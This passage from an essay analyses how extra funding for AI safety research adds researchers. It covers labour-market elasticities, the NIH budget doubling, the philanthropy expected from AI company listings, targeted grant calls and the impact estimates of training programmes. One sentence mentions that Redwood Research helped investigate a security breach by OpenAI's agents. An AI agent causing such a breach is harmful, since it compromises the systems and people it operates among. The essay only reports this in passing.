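G × e_s / (e_s + e_d)

and the share of new posts that adds a researcher to the field is e_s / (e_s + e_d).

If e_s is 0.5 and e_d is 1, the share is 0.5 / 1.5, or a third. Six new posts at MIRI would then add two researchers to the field and leave other employers with four fewer. Open Philanthropy's estimate implies a cost of $250,000 to $375,000 a year for each hire, so each additional researcher would cost $750,000 to $1.125 million a year.

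If each of the 108 researchers in McAleese's figure for 2016 costs $250,000 a year, the field spends $27 million a year. The $1.5 million grant raises that spending by 5.6 per cent, pay by 3.7 per cent and the number of researchers by 1.9 per cent, from 108 to 110. About two-thirds of the extra money goes into higher pay, mostly for people who were already in the field.

These elasticities are only illustrative, as nobody seems to have estimated either of them for AI safety. One reason to set e_d to 1 is that a nonprofit with a fixed salary budget can afford about one per cent fewer people when pay rises by one per cent. A rich company might replace a lost researcher at almost any salary, which would make e_d lower and the share of additional posts higher.

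There is less to go on for e_s, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Supply elasticity (e_s), with e_d = 1 | Share of new posts that is additional | Cost per additional researcher-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | $2.75 million to $4.13 million |
| 0.5 | 33% | $750,000 to $1.13 million |
| 1 | 50% | $500,000 to $750,000 |
| 2 | 67% | $375,000 to $563,000 |

Estimates from other occupations don't narrow this range much. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) cites an elasticity of 1.4 for the supply of teachers to a single Norwegian school. For nurses at a single hospital, it cites one study that found 1.3 to 3.8 and another that found 0.1. These estimates also measure supply to one employer, not to a whole occupation. A hospital that raises its pay can attract nurses from the hospital down the road, so the supply of nurses to one hospital should be more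 elastic than the supply of nurses in general. Similarly, MIRI might easily attract more applicants by paying more, but many of them could come from other safety groups.

The 2014 article was instead about how many extra jobs result when one more person decides to enter an occupation, which in the same model is e_d / (e_s + e_d). Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* also uses these ratios to discuss the effect of an extra applicant. The shares for an extra applicant and an extra post add up to one. With the elasticities in the example, one more person who wants to do safety research adds two-thirds of a researcher to the field, and one more post adds a third.

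80,000 Hours suggested that an extra applicant to the charity sector might create between half a job and one job, because people who care strongly about charity work won't leave when pay falls slightly. But if they would do the work for less, many are already doing it, so higher pay will not attract many more. Dedicated staff would therefore make grants less effective at enlarging the field, at least if pay adjusts until everyone who wants a job at the going rate has one.

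### Queues for posts at fixed pay

In many nonprofits, pay does not adjust like that. An organisation may set salaries on a fixed scale and hire as many people as its budget allows, even if that leaves out plenty of qualified people who would accept the same salary. These people work in other jobs while they wait for a post to open.

Suppose that 150 qualified people want to do safety research at the going salary but there are only 100 posts, which leaves a queue of 50. A donor pays for one more post. If MIRI fills it from the queue, the field has 101 researchers. If MIRI hires someone from a university group instead, the group can replace them from the queue at the same salary. No employer has to raise its pay, so none has to cut a post. However many researchers change jobs, the last vacancy is filled by someone from the queue, and the field still grows by one. Until the queue runs out,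 supply at the going salary is almost perfectly elastic, so e_s is very large and e_s / (e_s + e_d) is close to one.

Nearly every new post is then additional, and an additional researcher-year costs little more than the original $250,000 to $375,000. Some of the gain is still lost because vacancies take time to fill, and the next person in the queue may be somewhat less able than the last one hired. Some of those waiting may also be doing safety research already, as Demski planned to do after he left MIRI in 2024.

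By contrast, when applicants are already queuing for places, an extra one achieves almost nothing because they only make the queue longer. 80,000 Hours gives the example of British medical training, where the number of places is close to fixed.

Some employers, by contrast, are short of qualified applicants rather than money. Kuhn describes the trading firm Jane Street as hiring every qualified person it can find. One more qualified applicant then means one more employee, but more money for salaries might not add any. 80,000 Hours put GiveWell in this category because GiveWell had such difficulty finding people who met its criteria. In a comment on Kuhn's essay, Christiano doubted that such employers were exceptions to supply and demand. He argued that they must set their hiring standard somehow and will probably raise it as more good people enter the sector. If so, an extra applicant adds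 less than one employee in the long run.

In November 2016, MIRI had more promising candidates than it could afford to take on for a three-month trial. It estimated that each extra $75,000 a year would pay for one more trial over the next eighteen months, up to a limit of three to five extra trials. It thought that with steady funding it could "fairly quickly convert marginal donations into AI safety researchers". MIRI was asking for donations at the time, and a trial does not always lead to a job. Still, this is direct evidence that a lack of money was keeping some candidates out of MIRI, but it doesn't show that they had no other way into the field.

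Other posts had no candidates waiting to fill them. MIRI won a $75,000 grant for a project with Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, and a new postdoc, but could not fill the postdoc position in time and had to cancel the project. It also left a post for a specialist in type theory, a branch of logic and computer science, vacant for at least six months while it trained other new staff. MIRI reported both in its review of 2016. Even at an organisation with seven researchers, extra funding might or might not add a researcher, depending on the post it was meant for.

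### The doubling of the NIH budget

A single grant to MIRI could not have changed the market for researchers much. The effects of a large funding increase are probably best documented for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of basic biological research. Its budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of 76 per cent after general inflation. Growth then almost stopped, and by 2007 the budget was worth 6.6 per cent less in real terms than in 2004.

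Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) found in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that the number of postdocs grew quickly during the doubling, while the number of principal investigators, the senior scientists who run laboratories, hardly changed. Many of the new postdocs were foreign-born, and about half of these had trained outside the United States. The supply of junior researchers, at least, grew in response to the money within five years.

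Much of the money went into larger grants. Between 1997 and 2003, the number of new awards NIH made each year under its main research programme rose by 30 per cent, from 3,476 to 4,526. The average award grew by 59 per cent before adjusting for inflation, from about $217,000 to $345,000. A larger award can fund more staff, so this doesn't show that most of the money went into higher pay. But the doubled budget did not support twice as many independent scientists.

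Young researchers suffered most when the growth stopped. NIH funded 20.5 per cent of applications from people seeking their first major grant in 2003, but only 14.7 per cent in 2006. The number of such grants fell from 1,720 to 1,384, although applications rose. The success rate for previous grant holders fell from 35 to 24 per cent. About three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs in the 1970s, but Freeman and Van Reenen thought that no more than 20 to 30 per cent of the much larger number in the 2000s could expect a position in academic research. Scientists responded to the cuts by writing more proposals, which left them less time for research.

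Freeman and Van Reenen explain the problem with a simple model of the number of researchers:

K_t = I_t + (1 − δ) × K_(t−1)

K_t is the number of researchers this year, I_t is the number who enter, and δ is the fraction of last year's researchers who leave. A field of 600 that loses 10 per cent of its members each year needs 60 entrants a year to stay the same size. To reach 900 in a single year it would need 360 entrants, but after that it would need only 90 a year, a quarter of the number that universities and laboratories had expanded to train. If the field grew by 60 a year for five years instead, it would need between 120 and 144 entrants a year, and the fall to 90 afterwards would be much smaller. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that disruption grows more than in proportion to the speed of expansion, so that setting up five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as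 setting up one. On that assumption, gradual growth is also less disruptive overall.

They found no clear sign that the doubling raised scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories, for example, grew at a steady rate after 1999. They admit that nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling, or whether quality improved. So the case for gradual growth rests more on the model and on what happened to young scientists' careers than on any measured loss of research.

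The fall in funding also affects how to count additional researchers. A postdoc who entered biology because of the doubling and left in 2006 because of the cuts was additional, but only for a few years. By then many trained people were waiting for a limited number of senior positions, so extra money for such positions would have added more independent scientists in 2006 than it had in 1998.

### The money expected from AI company listings

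AI safety may soon have a funding boom of its own. In September 2026 Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic listed in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had earlier estimated that intended giving from leading American AI companies' wealth was at least $37 billion a year.

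Most of this money will probably go to other causes. But AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours AI safety among other causes. Even one per cent of $37 billion would be $370 million a year, enough to pay for 1,480 researchers at $250,000 each. That is about twice the 750 or so technical FTEs that the field now has if McAleese's growth rate has held.

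The formula for additional posts works only for small changes, but its reasoning can be extended to larger ones. Suppose the field now spends $250,000 on each of 750 researchers, or $187.5 million a year, and existing employers keep their salary budgets fixed when the new money arrives. Total spending then roughly triples. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, pay would double and the field would gain about 330 researchers. With an elasticity of 2, pay would rise by 44 per cent and the field would gain about 800. The field would grow by the full 1,480 only if that many qualified people were waiting for posts and employers could supervise them. Across these cases, an additional researcher-year costs between $250,000 and about $1.1 million. The 2016 salary figure is probably too low for today, so actual costs would be higher.

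Both cases probably exist in AI safety at the same time. At junior level the field looks more like a queue, as it did for MIRI's trial candidates in 2016, and a grant that pays for a junior post is likely to add a researcher if someone has time to supervise them. Experienced people who can lead a project or train others take years to develop, so in the short run a donor who funds another senior post is mostly paying to move someone from one safety employer to another, or to keep them from moving. Supervisors become scarcer as the field takes on more junior researchers, so after a large enough increase in funding, further junior grants would be less likely to add researchers.

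New donors also make it more likely that a grant only replaces somebody else's money. In 2016 MIRI had few other potential sources for $500,000. If dozens of wealthy AI company employees are looking for safety groups to support, a well-known group that one of them turns down will probably find the money elsewhere. A donor is then more likely to create an additional post by funding an organisation that others have overlooked or work that nobody has yet proposed.

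The timing of the money could also cause trouble. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so much of the money may arrive at once. How much they give will also depend on the share prices of AI companies, which have been volatile. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what investors think those companies are worth, and gives the example of Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and helped to investigate a security breach by OpenAI's agents. A sharp fall could leave safety groups unable to pay the people they had just hired, much as happened to NIH-funded laboratories when the doubling ended.

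Freeman and Van Reenen suggested that each NIH grant include an extra payment into a stabilisation fund, which universities would use to support researchers when budgets stopped growing. Donors to AI safety could do something similar by selling shares when they can and spreading the proceeds over several years. The field would have fewer new posts in 2027, but more of the people who filled them might still be there in 2032.

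## Drawing researchers from other fields

It takes years to train someone to lead a safety project, but other fields already have people with that kind of experience. A machine learning professor or an economist may also bring students and a permanent job. If money can persuade such people to work on AI safety, the field can gain senior researchers without training them or taking them from another safety organisation. Funders usually try to attract them with an open call, announcing a topic and inviting outside researchers to propose projects. The best evidence on how scientists respond comes from medical research.

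### The price of a change of direction

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to get biomedical scientists to change topic. Many NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also issues calls on topics it chooses. In the calls Myers studied, it set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children (Myers, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*). Scientists can ignore a call and enter the ordinary competitions instead, so their choices show how much they value money relative to staying close to their own work.

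To measure how close a call was to a scientist's earlier publications, Myers used an algorithm designed to find related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. It scores two documents, a and b, by the topics they share:

Sim(a, b) = Σ w_(j,a) × w_(j,b), where w_(j,x) = λ_(j,x) × √(1 / f_j)

The sum runs over all topics j, where f_j is the frequency of topic j across all documents and λ_(j,x) rises with the number of times topic j occurs in document x. Two papers that both frequently mention a rare virus therefore score much higher than two that both mention cells.

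Scientists applied in only about one in 1,800 of Myers's roughly 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call. Similarity mattered much more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. In several checks Myers ran, a one-standard-deviation rise in similarity increased the chance of applying three to nine times as much as a one-standard-deviation rise in the money on offer.

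For a scientist to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work, the grant money they can expect, allowing for the chance of rejection, has to rise about fourfold. One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, also in monkeys, would be about as similar to that work as the average next project, and testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be one standard deviation more similar. The virologist's expected grant money would have to rise about fourfold for them to move from the dengue project to the one on the HIV relative.

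NIH paid far less extra than that, with awards under these calls only 8 to 9 per cent larger than ordinary awards in the same research area and year. With a premium that small, a call mostly attracts people who already work close to its topic.

The price of moving researchers could be lower in AI safety. A single piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000, whereas a machine learning researcher can study a new question on the same computers. NIH staff also told Myers that they used calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. If scientists were avoiding those areas for other reasons, part of the price reflects how unattractive the topics were rather than how far scientists had to move. But an economist who takes up AI alignment moves much further than a virologist who switches to a different virus. Myers's estimate is for small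 moves, and there is no good reason to think it scales proportionally to large ones.

Myers also studied how winning affected scientists' later work by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years, about as long as a standard NIH research grant lasts. Myers suggested that a lasting change of focus might take much larger sums.

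The calls may still have been good value as a way to buy research. According to the published article, the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost. But a donor who wanted more researchers would have gained each one only for about the length of a grant.

### Applicants who don't win

A call can also influence people who receive no money from it. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, studied 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. They matched all applicants with similar scientists in the same fields who could have applied but did not, and measured how much closer each person's publications came to the text of the call.

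Applicants moved towards the topic more than non-applicants did, but winners did not move significantly more than losers. Differences in how much winners and losers published could not explain this second result.

Mancuso and Broström had expected that writing a proposal would change people's research, because applicants read about the topic, think of new projects and meet collaborators. Some unsuccessful applicants may then find other money or do a smaller version of the project. Earlier work that Mancuso and Broström cite supports this. Whether or not they won funding, 775 applicants to a Swiss programme for interdisciplinary research later published more than comparable scientists who had not applied.

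It is also possible that the Swedish applicants applied because they were already moving towards the topic, in which case the call changed very little. Matching on past work cannot rule this out, because a scientist's plans don't appear in their publications.

The Swedish result conflicts with Myers's finding that winners' papers were closer to the call's topic than losers' papers. Myers's design is better for judging the effect of the money, because budget limits unrelated to the proposals partly determined who won. But both results suggest that a funder should not assume everyone it pays has changed direction because of the money.

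### The pivot penalty

Scientists who do change direction tend to produce less influential work, at least at first. Ryan Hill and colleagues measured this in *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, using about 26 million papers from 1970 to 2020. For each paper they compared the journals in its reference list with the journals that its authors had cited in their recent earlier work:

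pivot = 1 − cosine similarity

A pivot of 0 means that a researcher drew on the same journals in the same proportions as before, and a pivot of 1 means that there was no overlap. Hill and colleagues called a paper high-impact if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. About 7 per cent of the papers with the smallest pivots were high-impact, compared with about 2 per cent of those with the largest. The penalty for large pivots appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, with and without funding, and has grown over the past five decades.

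These comparisons alone don't show that moving causes the loss, since researchers may, for example, change subject because their work is going badly. Covid-19 offers a better test because it gave scientists in many fields a sudden reason to move that was unrelated to how their own research was going. Papers about Covid-19 were cited unusually often overall, but those whose authors had moved furthest from their previous work still did worse than those whose authors had stayed closer to it.

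Citations are an imperfect measure of what a donor to AI safety wants. A newcomer may receive fewer simply because nobody in the new field knows their name. A modest paper on a neglected danger might also be worth more than a widely cited one on a crowded topic. But Hill and colleagues found signs of the penalty in other measures too. Preprints that involved large pivots were less likely to reach a journal, and inventors' patents showed a similar penalty.

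The penalty is also measured per paper, not over a career. Someone who stays in the new field for several years builds up recent work there, so their later papers count as small pivots. Decades of good work could then justify the early loss. But if scientists return to their old subject when the grant ends, as in Myers's data, the funder pays for the least productive years and gets few of the better ones.

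It is therefore odd that funders so rarely pay researchers simply to change fields. Myers knew of no grant meant only to let scientists change their laboratory's focus, because funders almost always expect research in return. The stipends MIRI offered in 2018 to programmers considering a move into AI safety were a very small exception.

### Renaming existing work

A researcher can also win a grant for a new topic without changing what they do. Suppose Maria has spent ten years studying why image classifiers fail on unusual photographs. A funder announces grants for AI safety, so she describes her next project as safety research and wins one. She would otherwise have done the same project with a grant from her national science agency. A count of AI safety researchers would go up by one even though her research hasn't changed.

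Maria may be acting honestly. Her research may help make AI systems safer, and her new funder may be glad to support it. Her old funder can also spend its money on someone else, though that person is more likely to work on computer vision than on AI safety. Renaming her research is a problem only if the new funder believes it has gained a researcher.

The fast-growing counts of safety papers are especially easy to inflate by renaming existing work. The count from the main machine learning conferences, for example, relies on titles and abstracts, which are the easiest parts of a paper to rewrite for a funder. Measures that compare a scientist's publications with the text of a funding call have a similar weakness, because Maria's papers will look closer to the call if she borrows the funder's vocabulary.

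Reference lists are harder to disguise than abstracts. If Maria's abstracts now mention safety but she still cites the same literature, she has probably renamed her work rather than changed it. The measure that Hill and colleagues used is too coarse here, because safety papers and other machine learning papers appear at the same conferences, so a real move between the two could barely register. One would have to compare the individual papers she cites, along with her methods, data and co-authors.

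Experts could also read a researcher's papers from before and after the grant, with words such as "alignment" and "safety" removed, and judge whether her research question had changed. One could then check whether she published less on her old subject, since a real move would leave less time for it unless the grant paid for extra staff. She might have moved without the grant, so the last step would be to compare her with similar applicants who were turned down.

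Nobody seems to have done this for AI safety. The Swedish study comes close, but Mancuso and Broström's finding that winners and losers both drifted towards the topic of the calls is ambiguous. Applicants could have become interested in the topic, or they could have described the same research in the language of the calls.

Some funders write rules that should discourage researchers from relabelling their existing work as safety research. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research on the risks from large numbers of interacting AI agents, excludes projects that mainly improve a system's performance and whose safety analysis is secondary, "regardless of framing". It also excludes the straightforward reuse of existing solutions, such as blockchain-based identity systems, and classical game theory with no credible way of extending to realistic AI agents.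 These rules stop game theorists from submitting their usual work under a new title, but the last one may also put off those who sincerely want to move into the field and have never run an experiment with AI agents.

### Who answers calls for AI safety research

The largest recent attempt to bring outsiders into the field is probably the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropic funders. Its initial £15 million was more than the roughly $12 million Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The call invited people "just beginning to explore" the subject, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that solving alignment would need researchers from many fields who might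 never have considered working on it.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, and total funding grew to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. It does not say how many of the applicants or winners had worked on alignment before, and its count of institutions does not distinguish long-standing safety groups from departments new to the subject. It does publish a list of the winners, so an outsider could look up their earlier work.

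One of the three projects that UK AISI chose to describe belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI, so that grant supports people already in the field. Another grant goes to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who design rules and incentives and will apply these tools to the control of AI systems. They seem to be moving into the field, though they are bringing methods they already know to a new problem.

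The third project is harder to classify. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test an algorithm for training AI models that Silverstein had already developed with a colleague. They plan to study whether it speeds up training and improves performance, and whether its predictability can help steer models towards safer behaviour. How much the grant changed their research depends on how much time they spend on the safety question and whether they would have studied it without the grant.

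A smaller UK AISI programme, the Challenge Fund, does address the counterfactual by calling for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". That is the right condition, but it relies on the word of applicants, who can gain up to £200,000 by saying they meet it. It also applies to the project, not the person, so a full-time safety researcher could honestly meet it with a project that nobody else would fund.

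In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, with support from Google.org. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes the call as open to researchers worldwide. Applications closed on 8 August, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* promised decisions in the autumn. Neither the announcements nor the call includes information about applicants' earlier involvement in AI safety. The grants are for up to $1 million and last one or two years, less time than NIH's influence on its winners took to fade.

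Funders could fill this gap cheaply by asking applicants, on the application form, what share of their time they had spent on AI safety over the past three years, who had paid for it, and what they would do if their application failed. Funders could check the first two answers fairly easily against publications and grant records. The third would be less reliable, but they could compare it with what rejected applicants went on to do.

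### An open call or a dedicated organisation

An open call and a grant to an organisation such as MIRI add researchers in different ways. MIRI hires someone full-time, so the main doubt is whether that person comes from another safety group. A professor who wins a grant usually keeps their job, and no safety group has to replace them. But the professor may spend only a day a week on the new subject, and a postdoc funded by the grant may do much of the work. That postdoc could be new to the field or come from a safety organisation.

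If each of the Alignment Project's 60 grants paid for a professor one day a week and a full-time postdoc for two years, together they would fund 72 full-time equivalents, almost a tenth of the 750 or so in the field. The £27 million would come to about £190,000 per additional researcher-year if all of this work were new to AI safety, and £375,000 if half of it would have happened anyway. The real staffing probably differs, but the example shows how much the missing information about researchers' earlier involvement in the field matters.

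Renaming is less of a risk at a dedicated organisation, because the employer sets the agenda and can see what its staff work on. An organisation can also keep people on the problem for many years, as MIRI did with Garrabrant and Demski. But the work then depends on one group of leaders. When MIRI's leaders lost confidence in technical research, their Agent Foundations team lost its employer. No single decision like that could end the work of 60 separate projects.

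A funding call can also reach people who would never apply for a job at a safety organisation because they already have a secure post or don't share its outlook. Unsuccessful applicants may still benefit the field. If the Swedish applicants changed direction because they had applied, then some of the 740 or so unsuccessful applications to the Alignment Project may have led to alignment research at no further cost to the funder. UK AISI also gave each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor for four weeks to help complete the proposal, so the 41 who were then turned down had already received some guidance.

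Academics who move into AI safety will need further grants to stay. They can leave the subject more easily than employees of safety organisations, because an economist whose grant runs out can return to economics without changing jobs. When UK AISI announced the first 60 awards, it said another round would open in the summer. It later said on its website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

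## What training programmes add

Training programmes take students and engineers who are interested in risks from AI but have done little or no research on them, whereas funding calls reach people who already know how to run a research project. Fellowships tend to advertise placement rates of 70 to 90 per cent. The best estimates of the share of participants who entered the field because of a programme are below 10 per cent, but these come from programmes that take people at an earlier stage than fellowships do.

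### From a first course to a first job

Newcomers often begin with an introductory course. In BlueDot Impact's well-known course, participants read set texts and discuss them in small groups with a facilitator. Some newcomers then go to a bootcamp. ML4Good (2026) runs free eight-day bootcamps in Europe, with one track for technical work and another for governance and strategy. Others join AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme in which small teams spend a few weeks on a research project.

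Mentored fellowships usually come after an introductory course. The largest, MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), pairs each fellow with an established researcher. Its summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks and provided a $15,000 stipend, housing and a computing budget. For its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS told applicants that its ideal candidate would know as much about AI safety as someone who had finished BlueDot's alignment course. After a fellowship, people look for a job, apply for a grant to work independently, return to a doctorate or do another fellowship.

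Some researchers attend several programmes. One left a job to join AI Safety Camp, took BlueDot's course at the same time, attended two rounds of MATS and then lived on a research grant. All three programmes could count this person as a success, so adding up their totals would count one researcher three times. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay looked at more than 600 current and former fellows of nine programmes and found that over 10 per cent had done another fellowship afterwards. One of the Camp's organisers rejects the idea of a pipeline, because someone who leads a project one year may join somebody else's team the next.

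### People who would not have come otherwise

The Camp's organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to assess its impact. Holton and Yagudin, who published the results in January 2024, tracked 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which ran online. They found 21 who had published nothing in the field before the Camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the Camp project or any follow-up to it. They then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related subject and might have published soon anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9 per cent of the 101, who had plausibly changed course after the Camp.

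They also surveyed people who had attended any of the camps, and 24 replied, about 10 per cent of all participants. Four said the Camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Four out of 24 is 17 per cent, but people whom the Camp helped a lot are probably more likely to answer the survey. If the Camp was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, the rate is 4 out of 249, or 1.6 per cent. Holton and Yagudin thought the 7.9 per cent was the most reasonable figure and widened it to a range of 5 to 10 per cent, to which they gave a 70 per cent probability.

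In a sample of 101 people, chance alone would produce a range about that wide, so the estimate barely allows for mistakes about who would have entered the field anyway. Those mistakes could be large. All eight had applied to the Camp, so they were already interested in the subject and may have entered the field without it. But some of the 13 people whom Holton and Yagudin removed may have needed the Camp to move into AI safety from another branch of AI.

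Arb also had a conflict of interest, which it disclosed. Its directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the Camp and had friends in its community. Sam Holton carried out the investigation independently, but the directors and the Camp's organisers could comment on the report before publication. The report also uses Leech as its example of a typical researcher among the survey respondents who called the Camp pivotal. Tracking people through their publications leaves less room for bias than the survey does, although somebody still had to decide which of the 21 had changed course. Holton wrote that he had expected almost everyone to be on the way into the field already and was surprised by the number of clear exceptions.

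To estimate the cost of each new researcher, Holton and Yagudin divided the Camp's annual budget by the number of researchers it would produce:

cost per new researcher = budget / (participants × share who are new)

The organisers had proposed a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants. At conversion rates of 5% and 10%, the cost per person converted ranges from $6,000, or $60,000 / (100 × 10%), to $60,000, or $300,000 / (100 × 5%). The two cases in between come to $12,000 and $30,000. All four assume that larger camps convert people at the same rate as smaller ones, although the number of participants had grown from 32 in the fourth camp to 130 in the ninth.

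Even $60,000 is far less than the $250,000 to $375,000 a year that Open Philanthropy's estimate implied for each new hire at MIRI. But the Camp's figure covers only a researcher's entry into the field. Holton and Yagudin estimate that supporting a researcher on a nonprofit grant costs about $80,000 a year. A donor who pays for training gets the later research at no further cost if a university, company or government pays the salary. If the field already has more capable people than it can afford to employ, as Holton and Yagudin acknowledge, training more of them will not advance it.

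In 2022 BlueDot Impact offered places on its alignment course to 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of £440 per student. It judged from their applications that 18 were already working on AI safety. In 2024 it looked up all 342 online and sent them a survey. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* puts the number then working more or less full-time on AI safety at 123, or 36 per cent of the intake.

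That is an increase of 105 people. When they applied, 85 of them said they wanted to work in AI safety and had some idea of how to do so. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not be in the field without the course. Twenty out of 342 is about 6 per cent, only a sixth of the placement rate. The proportions at the Camp were similar. Of the 101 people tracked, 48 had published something in AI or AI safety, but only eight, or 8 per cent, had plausibly changed course. BlueDot's spending works out at about £7,500 for each of the 20, near the lower end of the range for the Camp.

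The two estimates agree, but they could share the same error, because both rely on people's earlier actions or plans to predict what they would otherwise have done. After ChatGPT came out, some people who had no plans to work on AI safety when they applied to BlueDot would probably have become interested by 2024 without a course, and that would make 20 too high. But plenty of people who want a career in AI safety never get one, so the course may have been decisive for some of the 85, which would make 20 too low. BlueDot's count is also not limited to technical researchers.

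### Fellowships and people already on their way

Fellowships have higher placement rates than courses, but they also select much more strictly. MATS accepted 15 per cent of 429 applicants in the winter of 2023–24. In the summer of 2026, about 2,200 people applied and about 120, or 5 per cent, received offers, according to MATS's analysis of its own admissions (MATS, 2026). In its advertisement for that programme, MATS reported that about 80 per cent of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. Clay's figure for the nine fellowships he studied, including MATS, was also about 80 per cent, but he later said he had used no formal definition of working in AI safety.

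Strict selection makes a high placement rate weaker evidence that a programme helped its participants. A programme that picks the 120 most promising people out of 2,200 will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Clay left open what fellows would have done otherwise and asked for collaborators to help find out.

MATS has asked its fellows more directly than most programmes what they would be doing without it. At the start of the 2023–24 winter programme, 24 per cent said they would most likely be doing independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13 per cent said they would be doing it with one. Another 21 per cent expected to be working at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13 per cent expected to be taking classes. As many as 37 per cent therefore expected to spend the winter on alignment research anyway. The question covered only that winter,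 so the answers do not show whether an engineer at a technology company would have moved to a safety group the following summer.

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people, or 46 per cent, replied. Of these, 78 per cent were working in alignment: 49 per cent had a job or internship and 29 per cent were doing independent research. The share among all alumni would be about 36 per cent if no non-respondents were in the field, and about 90 per cent if all of them were. Clay looked people up instead of relying on replies and found a figure similar to the survey's, which suggests the true share was nearer the top of this range.

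MATS also asked these alumni about their publications, and reports that 78 per cent thought a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Only 68 per cent had published any alignment research, so the figure presumably means 78 per cent of those who had, or roughly 38 people. Because MATS combined the two answers, readers can't tell how confident these alumni were. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. Alumni could give the same answer whether they would otherwise have written a different post that year or never gone into research.

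Thirty per cent of the alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, as did 35 per cent in an earlier survey. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, sees this as a sign that MATS attracts people who would have found their way into alignment research anyway. It is some evidence of that, but people willing to work unpaid may also value the mentoring highly because they can't get it elsewhere. Going without a stipend was also easier because MATS provided housing and food, and some alumni had savings or a job to return to. Unlike applicants, the alumni also knew how useful the programme had been to them when they answered.

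A funder can learn more from the answers about the stipend than about the programme. After the earlier survey, MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it admit about 18 more people, over a quarter of the 2023–24 winter cohort. It knew of one person who had been put off by the lower rate. If pay has so little effect on fellows' decisions, a donor who wants more fellows should fund extra places before higher stipends.

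In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 of the 123 respondents credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. MATS treats these results as an upper bound on its impact, because alumni who have done well are more likely to answer. Better skills make someone a better researcher wherever they work, but a stronger CV or a good reference mainly helps them get a job ahead of another applicant. In that case, the field gains only if the employer would otherwise have hired a weaker candidate or nobody.

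A fellowship can also discourage people. One respondent to the 2024 survey felt after MATS that they had no place in the AI safety community, and became less involved. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without the programme, and was unsure whether going into it was a good thing.

### What the programmes publish

At least $70 million has gone into AI safety training programmes. In 2026 Thomas-Walters, who was new to AI safety and had no stake in the programmes, checked what 17 of them had published about their results. She used AI to find the claims and then compared every figure with the original page.

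| What a programme might publish | Programmes that did, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
| Measures of success fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Limitations, next to the headline figure | 2 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |

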